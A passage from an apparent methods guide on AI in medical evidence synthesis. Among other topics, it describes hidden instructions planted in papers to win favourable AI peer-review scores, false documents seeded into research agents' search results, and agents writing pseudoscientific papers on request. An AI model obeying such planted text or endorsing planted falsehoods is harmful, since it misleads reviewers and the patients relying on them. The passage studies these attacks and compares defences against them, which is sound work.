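- whether a small language model that reads all the passages together considers them sufficient

In pairs of sufficient and insufficient evidence, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. It misjudged about one pair in six, so it is accurate enough to suggest which papers need a second look but not to certify that a text is complete.

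Some tests of whether a tool can detect unanswerable questions are too easy. Chen and colleagues found that counting the words shared by the question and the passage could distinguish answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. This fell to 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A review team should therefore test its tool with questions that the right trial's abstract doesn't answer, rather than with a paper on another subject.

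A tool that lists what is missing is more useful to reviewers than one that only abstains. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that breaks a question into required facts, then either finds passages that together contain all of them or lists the ones still missing. For the beta-blocker review, it might find the patients' ejection fraction in the text and list the deaths in each group as missing.

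Ordinary software can catch some cut-off text before a model processes it. If a paper mentions "Table 3" and the converted file has no third table, the conversion probably lost it. The extraction form should also have separate entries for "not in the supplied text" and "not reported in the full paper". For example, an abstract alone isn't enough to establish that a trial didn't report deaths.

### Caveats lost in the summary

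After Mohammadi added the instruction, most of the remaining errors in his test were answers that overstated the material. For example, a model changed "most programmes require 6.5" to "the required score is 6.5". Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found an added or overstated claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers and found such claims in 17% and 19%. These rates are rough because Mohammadi's own labels often differed from both judges'.

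The largest study of such overstatement in science is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it did any of the following:

- made a general claim without saying how many people it applied to ("parental warmth is protective")
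- used the present tense
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had broad conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

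Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of full articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, and found that the models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds ratios overstate the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. For example, LLaMA 3.3's odds were 39 times those of the original abstracts, while the raw counts for medical abstracts were 89 and 20, a ratio of about 4.5.

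A bigger problem is that the main score seems to measure grammatical tense. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee report the same number of summaries that became broad as summaries that moved from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt. Changing "did not result in more" to "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation, though few doctors would be misled by it. A summary that said "beta-blockers reduced heart attacks" and omitted the patients' ejection fraction could count as faithful. The study is good evidence that models change how findings are worded, but weaker evidence of how often they omit a condition that matters.

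They do give examples of serious losses. The table compares one trial's conclusion about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, with LLaMA 3.3's summary.

| | Trial's conclusion | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Comparator | Placebo | Missing |
| Dose and duration | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week for 26 weeks | Missing |
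| Outcome | Better blood sugar control, no effect on body mass index | Better blood sugar control |
| Certainty | A result from one trial | "Effective and safe", with no qualification |

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with models from 2026. Mohammadi's results suggest that models released after early 2025 still overstate, but his material was about visas, universities and software, so it doesn't show how often current models overstate trial results.

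### Keeping the conditions with the claim

The control is to require population, comparator, dose, outcome and certainty on the extraction form and include them in every claim in the summary. A separate check then compares each finished sentence with these fields and flags anything missing or added. In the dulaglutide example, it would flag the missing comparator and the word "safe".

For the beta-blocker trials, such a sentence might read: "In four trials of patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%, those assigned to beta-blockers had a lower combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure than those assigned to none." The sentence is long, but each condition affects which patients a doctor would treat. To shorten a summary, the team should cut whole claims before cutting their conditions.

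The fields should come from the methods and results sections because the abstract may omit the caveats. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in research evaluating AI describe a finding about particular models as if it applied to AI in general. A model that faithfully summarised one of those abstracts would repeat the mistake.

A team can test whether its system keeps these conditions by having it summarize texts full of narrow claims. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) builds such texts from at least three or four claims, each limited to a particular region, period or customer group. A medical version could limit each claim to one dose and one patient group, and the team would count how many of those limits remain in the summary.

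The conditions also need to be in the same sentence or table row as the result. If a review gives the ejection fraction only at the top of a section, a retrieval system may later extract a paragraph from further down, and the next model will receive the result without the information about which patients it applies to.

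## Misleading documents and hidden instructions

A model can report a result with all its conditions and still mislead readers if the source is deliberately deceptive. A *false document* makes a plausible but untrue claim. For example, a professional-looking report might state that beta-blockers halve deaths in patients with normal heart function. A *hidden instruction* is text in a document meant for the model rather than the human reader, such as a request for a favourable assessment.

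False documents and hidden instructions need different controls. A false document could mislead a person as well as a model, so someone has to check its claims. People usually don't see a hidden instruction, and the rest of the document may be true, so the team has to stop the model from following the instruction.

### How often research agents adopt a false conclusion

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of false documents on research agents. The researchers chose one false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, confirmed by hand that it was false, and generated documents that supported it. They kept the 5,933 documents that five models with web search all classified as false, and added some of them to the agents' search results without publishing anything online.

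The researchers counted a finished report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running separately on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. On average, the six combinations adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports when the researchers added one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

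The rate was 0% without a false document, which shows that the documents caused the errors. But this rate is a poor measure of the agents' accuracy, because the conclusions were too specific for an agent to reach by accident.

| What the researchers varied | Average adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| Apparent authority of the publisher | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
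| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, mixed 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| When the document arrived | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 67% of reports and WebThinker in 55%, but WebThinker was not necessarily the better judge. Zhu and colleagues split the rate into two parts:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a false document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion

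With Intern-S1-Pro, the figures were 94.0% × 80.9% = 76% for DeerFlow and 72.0% × 76.4% = 55% for WebThinker. WebThinker's figure was lower mostly because it found the false documents less often, and an agent that misses false documents may also miss real trials.

Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate fell to 8% when the publisher seemed to have little authority. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. A system might reasonably give more weight to files from its user than to web pages, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

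### Where to put the check

Three of the five models used to judge the documents also ran the agents. These three models classified the documents as false when judging was their only task, but when the same kind of document appeared during research, 50% to 76% of their reports endorsed its conclusion.

This doesn't prove that the models are good at detecting false documents. The researchers revised or dropped any document that a model failed to flag, so the final set contained only documents that every model flagged. They also report no results for genuine documents, so a model that called every document false would have passed. Judging the documents was probably also easier than the agents' task, because the agents' search results could contain several false documents that supported one another.

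Even so, the contrast suggests that a team should have each document judged as a separate task before it enters the agent's notes. The 85.5% rate for documents that arrive late is a reason to close the source list before writing begins and to put any later addition through the same check.

The check adds a round of searching for every document and raises false alarms. If one document in 1,000 were false, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct, even if the check were as accurate as CiteAudit was on references. A person would therefore have to look at each flagged document.

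Zhu and colleagues tested two less resource-intensive defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to verify every claim that affected the conclusion, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% to 57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

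Using both defences together worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, compared with 57% and 58% for the single defences, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection as the writer, so it could find the false documents again. A final check should therefore use sources that the team obtained separately, such as the trial reports themselves.

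### Why agents stop looking

*DRNOISE* (2026), also from July, helps explain the failures. Its 100 tasks involve questions such as which supplier met two conditions. An agent can work out each answer from two separate chains of records, but no single record contains it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary containing a wrong answer.

| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it |
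| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 made an average of 7.1 searches per task without the false summary and 4.5 with it. It retrieved a complete chain of records in 45 tasks without the summary and only 16 with it. When it received all the records directly, along with the summary, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. It could evidently weigh the evidence in most cases but often stopped searching before it had collected enough. In some cases, though, it repeated the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it.

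A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two versions that told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote those versions knowing what the trap was. The added summary was also wrong in every task, so the test can't measure how much time such an instruction wastes when the summary is right.

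Systematic reviewers already follow a version of the stronger instruction by taking their numbers from trial reports. A website's summary of REBOOT can help the team find the trial, but the team shouldn't use it to fill in any field on the extraction form.

### Hidden instructions in papers

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 public preprints containing hidden instructions that asked AI peer reviewers for favourable assessments or particular content. These instructions stay in the file when a review team downloads it, so a model used to appraise the study's risk of bias might follow them too.

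AI peer review is the closest tested case. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) added instructions to 100 computer science papers, and the average score from five models rose from 5.72 to 7.33 out of 10. With more sophisticated insertions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview accepted 84.1% of papers that deserved rejection, up from 19.9%, and GPT-5.4 accepted 51.6%, up from 32.7%.

They then compared defences, using an open model trained to review papers:

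| Condition | Weak papers accepted |
| --- | --- |
| No inserted text | 30.1% |
| Inserted text, no defence | 48.3% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 43.6% |
| SafeReview, which retrains the model against successive attacks | 38.2% |
| Detector that rejects every paper it flags | 10.6% |

SafeReview's result is less impressive than it looks. Xin and colleagues present the 38.2% acceptance rate as the result under their strongest attack, but it matches their figure for a weaker one. Under the strongest attack, SafeReview accepted 45.3% of weak papers, compared with 56.4% for the undefended model. They also emphasise that SafeReview's scores correlate better with human scores, at 0.409 under attack. But the correlation was only 0.391 on clean papers, and an attack is unlikely to improve a reviewer, so differences of this size may be noise.

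The detector also rejected 88.1% of good papers, which Xin and colleagues call severe over-blocking. But if every paper in that comparison contained inserted text, as the design suggests, most of the flags were correct and the mistake was to reject papers for being flagged. If a review team excluded every flagged trial, anyone could remove a sound trial from the evidence by tampering with its file. The team should instead get a clean copy of the flagged file and have a person read it.

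These results apply best to screening and bias appraisal, where a model judges a whole paper, as it does in peer review. They apply less to data extraction, because a person can check an extracted number against the trial report. Few teams could use SafeReview, since they mostly rely on commercial models they can't retrain. Xin and colleagues also tested it only on computer science papers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) calls the defences for peer review limited and asks for tests in that setting. Evidence synthesis needs its own tests for the same reason.

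### Five defences and their costs

| Defence | Hazard it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat retrieved text as data, never as instructions | Hidden instructions | Cheap, but the model may still obey |
| Give the model only text that a person can see | Hidden instructions | False alarms from scans and conversion errors |
| Restrict the sources | Both | Loses unpublished trials and other rare evidence |
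| Require independent corroboration | False documents | Delays or excludes new findings |
| Limit what the reading component may do | Mainly hidden instructions | The reader can't compare documents |

To separate data from instructions, the software marks each document as material to analyse and accepts commands only from the team. However, the model receives the commands and the document as one stream of text, so the marking works like a request that the model may not follow. A similar request, the warning in Xin and colleagues' test, lowered wrongful acceptances by less than five points.

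Software can find hidden text by comparing the words in the file with the words on the page image. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Beyond Imitation*. They inserted text into 50 rejected papers, and it strongly influenced all four review systems they tested. One system detected the text in eight papers, which they attribute partly to it receiving each page as both an image and text. That detection rate is poor, so ordinary software should do the comparison rather than a review system.

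The software must look for differences in wording, not just for invisible text, which is often harmless. For example, a scanned trial report from 1985 may have an invisible text layer that makes it searchable. Checking only the words misses anything in the figures, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* lists figures as another route for manipulation. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) proposes a defence that covers both text and figures.

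Restricting sources works only if the software verifies where each document came from. The most persuasive documents in Zhu and colleagues' test looked like papers from leading institutions, but no journal had published them, and a search for their database records would have revealed this. Since Cochrane forbids limiting a search by publication status, the team should still search for unpublished work and have a person approve any source without a database record.

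The last defence is to give one component a single document and a form to fill in. It can't search, open other files or write the report, so a hidden instruction should affect only one row of the evidence table. The form matters as much as the separation. In Teo and colleagues' test, one system had a final component that never received the inserted text and worked from other components' reviews. They suggest that this helped to keep its score down, and a judge model's estimate of the score rose by only 0.72 points. But the system's own score rose by 1.32, more than that of either other system that gave scores. The inserted text probably influenced the score through the reviews. A form limited to numbers, fixed options and short quotations that software can find on the visible page leaves much less room for such influence than free text does.

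None of this stops authors from making weak evidence sound stronger, which requires no false facts or hidden instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites an experiment in which rewriting a paper's presentation without changing its data or results raised AI reviewers' scores by 1.21 points out of 10.

### A true finding with one source

Requiring corroboration is the most natural defence against false documents, but it can also exclude a true finding that has only one source so far. REDUCE-AMI came out in 2024, more than a year before REBOOT and BETAMI–DANBLOCK. A rule requiring two large modern trials would have kept its result out of reviews during that time, while many sources supported the older advice to prescribe beta-blockers.

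Zhu and colleagues' instruction to verify avoids this problem because either a primary source or several independent ones can satisfy it. The REDUCE-AMI report is a primary source, so it passes. But a false document that looks like a trial report can also pass, which may be one reason agents with this instruction still adopted 37% to 57% of the false conclusions.

| Rule for accepting a claim | True trial with one report | False claim copied by several websites | False document that looks like a trial report |
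| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any two sources | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Two independent sources | Rejects | Rejects, if the team traces the copies | Rejects |
| One primary source, or two independent ones | Accepts | Rejects, if the team traces the copies | Accepts |
| The same, but outside records must confirm the primary source | Accepts | Rejects, if the team traces the copies | Usually rejects |

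The last rule seems best for a review. It requires corroboration that the study took place, and a team can get this long before anyone repeats the finding. For a trial, the team can look for a registration from before the first patient enrolled, a matching journal record and a reply from the investigators at an address the team found independently.

The team should also ask for the underlying data when a result is surprising. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a controlled study in which access to code, logs and execution traces raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. That study wasn't about medical trials, but patient records could similarly reveal problems that aren't visible in a polished article.

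A finding that passes should enter the review as the result of one trial, with a GRADE rating that reflects how little evidence there is. The team can then pool the results with and without it to show how much the pooled result depends on it. If the records don't confirm the trial, the team should list it as awaiting verification and keep looking, because small or old trials often left few records. A registered trial whose investigators invented the patients can pass even the strictest version of the rule.

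## Synthetic data

Synthetic data can refer to invented patients, a model's answers to a survey, or fake papers that a team plants to test its software, and each type needs its own rule.

| What the name covers | Example | When it is legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented or machine-written studies | A paper reports a beta-blocker trial that nobody ran | Never, if the data are invented. A model may write up real observations if the researchers check the text and disclose the model's role. |
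| Model-generated respondents or records | A model answers a survey as 1,000 imaginary heart patients | For planning a study, or for sharpening an estimate that rests on real people |
| Artificial test cases | A team adds a made-up trial report to see whether its tool catches it | When the team labels every case and removes it before the analysis |

Some researchers also use the term "synthetic control group" for patients from old hospital records whom they compare with a trial's patients. The patients in the records are real, so the concern is whether the two groups are similar enough to compare.

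### Paper mills

A paper mill is a business that produces manuscripts, often with made-up data, and sells them to researchers who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 400,000 papers from the past 20 years may have come from paper mills. The publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper mill articles after it bought another publisher, Hindawi.

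Scancar and colleagues trained a small language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. It then screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245 (9.87%).

That percentage isn't an estimate of how many papers are fake, and Scancar and colleagues say that a flag doesn't establish misconduct. The model was 91% accurate on test papers, but it was trained on an unusual set of genuine papers, drawn from four leading journals, Scandinavian and Finnish institutions, and the most cited Taiwanese research. The only genuine papers from mainland China were from the four journals. The model therefore wasn't trained to distinguish paper-mill products from ordinary papers by Chinese hospitals, which may partly explain why it flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers. Even if it wrongly flagged only 5% of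 genuine papers, almost half of its flags would be false.

The screen also excluded clinical trials and literature reviews, because paper mills probably use different templates for those. Its results are good evidence of a serious problem in laboratory cancer research, but they provide little information about the randomised trials that medical reviews pool.

### Formulaic papers from real data

Other doubtful papers analyse real data badly. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines people across the United States and makes the records public. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes large numbers of papers that each link one measurement in the survey to one disease. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide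 and Nakayama, 2026) reports that about four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 from January to early October 2024.

A survey with 100 measurements and 50 diseases has 5,000 possible measurement-disease pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 250 of them would look statistically significant even if no measurement was related to any disease. Someone could run all 5,000 tests and publish the 250 "findings" one at a time without inventing any data, but the findings would be worthless.

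The growth extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mention any of 36 health data sources. For nine of the sources, the 2025 count was above the range they had forecast from 2014 to 2022 data. Papers mentioning those nine numbered 23,005 in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. The word "trends" appeared in the titles of 69% of the 2025 papers that used CDC WONDER, a US database of deaths and other health statistics, up from 20% in 2022.

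Spick and colleagues measure growth and wording, not quality, yet they call the excess papers low-value. Their forecasts also rest on only nine yearly counts. The evidence is weaker for some sources, such as UK Biobank, a British health database, where no title word rose by more than 4 percentage points. The largest change in genomics, their comparison field, was 2.5 points.

PLOS and Frontiers, two large publishers, have stopped considering studies based only on NHANES unless the authors add further research. A review team shouldn't apply the same rule, because some analyses of public data are sound. Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) still welcome them at *PLOS Medicine* in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets*. The team should look for a preregistered hypothesis and a correction for the number of tests run. It should also count NHANES participants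 once, however many papers use them, as it does with REBOOT's patients.

### Machine-written reviews

Reviews are even easier to mass-produce because they need no data. For *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer science preprints from 2020 to 2024 whose titles suggested they were literature reviews. Both the number of papers and their average score on an AI-text detector rose faster after 2022. Among ten recent reviews of one topic, pairs shared 60% to 70% of their references on average, which Lin and colleagues treat as a possible sign of a common machine source. This is weak evidence without a comparison from before ChatGPT, because people who review the same topic should cite many of the same papers.

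In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv began accepting review articles only after they had passed peer review, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026). Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out much unreliable work, and that AI models have removed this filter without making papers much easier to check.

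*PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of US$141,000 in staff costs for a conventional systematic review and a median cost of US$22.65 for one by LUMEN, a system of 11 model agents. The two figures don't cover the same work, but the difference would still be large if either were wrong by a factor of 100.

A machine-written review can be trustworthy and useful if people check it. PARIS uses 15 agents to turn a question into a draft manuscript, stopping three times for a person to make a decision. Cruz and colleagues audited two runs and found incomplete searches, study counts that changed as they passed between agents, and unrecorded human decisions. So far, only another agent has judged the quality of the drafts.

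Whoever wrote a review, a team doing its own synthesis should use it only to find trials, as it would a website's summary.

### Why AI-written text doesn't show that data were invented

Running an AI-text detector over every paper would not reliably identify invented trials. Even a perfect detector would show only whether a model wrote the text, and the person or model that wrote it may have had nothing to do with collecting the data.

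| | Real patients | Invented patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person wrote the text | An ordinary trial report | A traditional forgery |
| A model wrote the text | A sound trial whose authors wanted better English | A forgery produced in minutes |

A detector can flag text that a language model wrote or edited, but the review team needs to know whether the data are real. Lin and colleagues cite research which concluded that language models had processed more than 10% of scientific abstracts by 2024. Excluding those papers would remove many real trials, probably including a large share from countries where English is a second language. It would also keep forgeries from before ChatGPT, including manuscripts that paper mills were already selling in the 2010s.

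Polished writing is equally poor evidence that a study is real. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents, running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, by telling them to write a complete paper supporting each of 200 pseudoscientific claims. The agents almost never refused, and they took 3.5 to 14 minutes per paper on average.

The benchmark's main score somewhat exaggerates the problem. "Resistance" is 100 minus the average of three marks: how good the paper looks, how closely it keeps to the claim, and how persuasive it is. A well-written paper that refuted the claim would get full marks on the first and none on the other two, so its resistance would be only 67. The best agent scored 27.4, far below that. The agents were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that they would invent a study unprompted, but someone who wants a convincing paper about a trial that never happened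 can clearly get one.

### Checking whether a trial can be trusted

Cochrane has had a policy for authors and editors on *problematic studies* since 2021. It defines these as studies that raise "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings", whether or not a journal has retracted them. Under the policy, authors should leave potentially problematic trials out of their reviews.

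The definition deliberately doesn't mention fraud, because pooling a trial with false data does the same harm whether the data were forged or resulted from an honest failure. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* gives examples of honest failures, such as a coding mistake that swaps the drug and placebo groups or a fault in the computer service that randomises patients.

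The usual risk-of-bias tools don't detect these trials, because reviewers who use them assume that the report is true. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) therefore developed *INSPECT-SR*, a separate tool with 21 checks. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Part of the tool | Number of checks | What might raise a concern in a beta-blocker trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices after publication | 3 | Journals have retracted other trials by the same investigators |
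| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | The ethics committee has no record of the trial, or the investigators registered it after the last patient had finished |
| Text and figures | 2 | A table is identical to one in another trial's report |
| Results | 11 | The trial required an ejection fraction of at least 50%, but its patients include some at 45% |

Several checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a trial reports that 20 patients had an average of 0.47 previous heart attacks. The total number of heart attacks must be a whole number, but 0.47 × 20 is 9.4. A total of 9 would give an average of 0.45 and a total of 10 would give 0.50, so 0.47 is impossible. The check becomes less useful as groups get larger, and with 100 patients every average to two decimal places is possible.

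Other checks compare the reported data with what chance would produce. If investigators say they randomised 1,000 patients by the equivalent of a coin toss, two groups of exactly 500 would occur only about 2.5% of the time. One such result doesn't prove the data are fake, and many trials use methods that make the groups equal on purpose, but five trials from the same team that reported both coin-toss randomisation and equal groups would be much harder to explain. Reviewers also check the table of patients' starting characteristics, since groups formed at random should differ a little in age, weight and blood pressure.

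The tool doesn't add up a score. For each part, the reviewer decides between no concerns, some concerns and serious concerns, and the verdict on the trial should usually be at least as severe as the worst of the four. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Two people assess every eligible trial independently, before anyone extracts data or judges risk of bias.
2. If either finds serious concerns at any point, that person can stop.
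3. The two compare their judgements, agree on one and write down the reasons. They contact the investigators about anything unclear.
4. The team excludes trials with serious concerns. It runs the analysis with and without those that have some concerns.

In user testing, 40 people needed a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers would spend about 60 hours in total on 40 trials, which is feasible for a large review.

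No one knows how many invented trials the tool catches. Experts chose the 21 checks by voting on a longer list, and 37 of the 40 testers thought their own judgements reasonable, but neither the vote nor the testers' opinions measure accuracy. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against scoring the tool by whether journals retracted the trials it flags, because journals often fail to retract bad ones. They also accept that forgers could use the list of checks to evade them, perhaps with a language model's help. Checks within the paper are probably the easiest to evade, because a model can simulate 1,000 consistent patients, and every average calculated from them will be possible. A forger would need much more planning to get a dated entry in a trial register and a matching file at a hospital's ethics committee.

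Access to each patient's data also helps, because software can then look for repeated rows, impossible dates and other patterns that don't show up in averages. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, seven of the eight trials whose investigators shared patient data passed, and the eighth failed because of its team's earlier retractions. All 14 full reports without such data failed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the reviewers used a different checklist for those 14 and often failed them over registration, sample size or the main outcome, problems that patient data wouldn't have fixed.

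Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic, in *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, found that removing trials that failed preset criteria affected the conclusions of a third of the Cochrane reviews they examined. A single trial can be enough to change a recommendation, as when Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation on the Fetal Pillow, a device for difficult caesarean births, after a journal retracted a trial of it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the trial's abstract contained statistical anomalies that a trustworthiness check might have caught.

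Early users of INSPECT-SR haven't always applied it as its developers intended. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effect of exercise*, one author did the assessment alone, and the results had no influence on which trials the review included. *Fortified Human Milk Compared with Unfortified Human Milk* recorded concerns about trials partly because their reports didn't describe how group assignments were concealed. That is a risk-of-bias matter, which INSPECT-SR leaves to other tools, so a team that also uses a risk-of-bias tool could penalise a trial twice for the same weakness.

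For trials that predate registries, reviewers can mark the registration check "not applicable" and put more weight on the others.

### Synthetic respondents

Some guideline questions depend on people's opinions. The pooled analysis of patients with mildly reduced heart function found roughly one fewer event for every 100 patients who took beta-blockers for a year. A panel might want to know how many patients would take a daily pill for that benefit. Recruiting patients for a survey takes months, while a model can generate answers for 1,000 imaginary patients in an afternoon.

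A panel can use a language model's simulated patient answers to find out whether a question is confusing, test its analysis software and estimate how many real people it needs. The answers can't establish what patients want, because they are predictions based on the model's training and the description in the prompt. Asking 1,000 times instead of 100 reduces random error in the results but doesn't correct any consistent error.

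Studies that validate synthetic respondents can mislead if they report only averages. If half of real patients would take a pill and the model also predicts half, it may still have predicted the wrong answer for every individual, with the mistakes cancelling out. Its results for women, older patients or people on many other drugs could then be badly wrong. For each group they plan to report, researchers need to compare the synthetic answers with real answers to the same question from the same kind of patient.

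### Correcting the answers with real people

Statisticians have a method that uses the model's answers without trusting them, called *prediction-powered inference*. The panel asks some real patients, has the model predict each one's answer, and measures how far off the predictions are. It then applies that correction to the synthetic answers:

corrected estimate = mean of the synthetic answers + mean of (real answer − predicted answer)

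Suppose 60% of 1,000 synthetic patients would take the pill. For 100 real patients, the model predicts that 62% would take it, but only 50% say they would. The mean error is 50 − 62 = −12 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 12 = 48%.

The sum can be reordered as the real patients' 50% plus the difference between the two sets of predictions (60 − 62 = −2 points), which is why the answer is so close to 50%. The model contributes only this difference, a prediction that the wider group is slightly less willing than the 100 people the panel happened to ask.

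Whether this improves precision depends on how much the errors vary from person to person. If N is the number of synthetic answers and n the number of real people, then

variance of the corrected estimate = variance of the synthetic answers / N + variance of the errors / n

Using the real people alone gives

variance of the real estimate = variance of the real answers / n

The synthetic answers always increase the first sum, so the corrected estimate can be more precise only if the errors vary less than the real answers do. In the example, the model predicts 12 more yeses than there are, so it must be wrong about at least 12 of the 100 people. The table shows what happens if it is wrong about more.

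| Estimate | Result | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 synthetic answers, uncorrected | 60% | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |
| 100 real people only | 50% | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% |
| Corrected, model wrong about 12 people | 48% | 3.6 points | 41% to 55% |
| Corrected, model wrong about 24 people | 48% | 5.0 points | 38% to 58% |
| Corrected, model wrong about 50 people | 48% | 7.1 points | 34% to 62% |

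The uncorrected synthetic answers give the narrowest interval but are the least trustworthy. A model that correctly predicts the answers of 88 people in 100 adds as much precision as roughly 90 extra interviews. One that is correct for 76 adds no precision, and one that does no better than guessing makes the estimate worse. Even with a million synthetic answers, the standard error would fall only from 3.6 to 3.2 points in the best case.

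The consistency of a model's errors matters much more than their average size. If patients rated their willingness from 0 to 100 and the model overstated every rating by exactly 12, ratings from a handful of real patients would be enough to correct the error.

A refined version multiplies the model's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 gives the panel the real patients' 50%, and a weight of 1 gives it 48%. If the sample is large enough to choose the weight well, a poor model does little harm.

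The method requires the 100 people to be a random sample of the population that the synthetic patients represent, and the model must not have seen their answers. The panel must use the same model version and prompt for both sets of predictions. It also needs a separate correction for each question and each group, because an average error of 12 points could be 0 for men and 24 for women.

The same method works when the patients are real and the model supplies only a label. For example, a model could read 10,000 hospital records and classify each patient's heart function, while doctors check a random sample of 300.

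### Synthetic records never count as observations

A review team should never count a synthetic record as an observation. The record should not add to the number of participants, receive its own weight in a pooled result, or raise a GRADE rating by making the evidence look more precise.

The rule has to be strict because ordinary pooling treats synthetic patients as if they were real. Under the inverse-variance formula, the 100 real patients get a weight of 400 and the 1,000 synthetic ones get about 4,170. The pooled result is 59%, with an interval from 56% to 62%. The synthetic data have about ten times the weight of the real data, and anyone could increase that ratio by generating more answers with the model.

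The team can enforce the rule with a required origin field on every record:

| Label | What it covers | Use in the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | Somebody measured or asked a real person | Counts as an observation |
| Imputed | A statistical method filled a gap in a real person's record | The person counts once, and the analysis includes the added uncertainty |
| Model-generated | A model produced the answer, label or whole record | Only as a prediction that real observations correct |
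| Test case | Somebody made the record to test a tool | None |
| Unknown | Nobody has traced where the record came from | None until someone does |

The label on a model-generated record should also give the model, its version, the date, the prompt and any real data used to generate the record. Whoever creates a record labels it at once, since nobody can reliably recover its origin later. Software copies the label whenever it copies or summarises the record, and an average that mixes real and generated answers keeps the label "model-generated". The pooling program accepts only observed and imputed records, and counts the participants itself instead of taking a number from the text.

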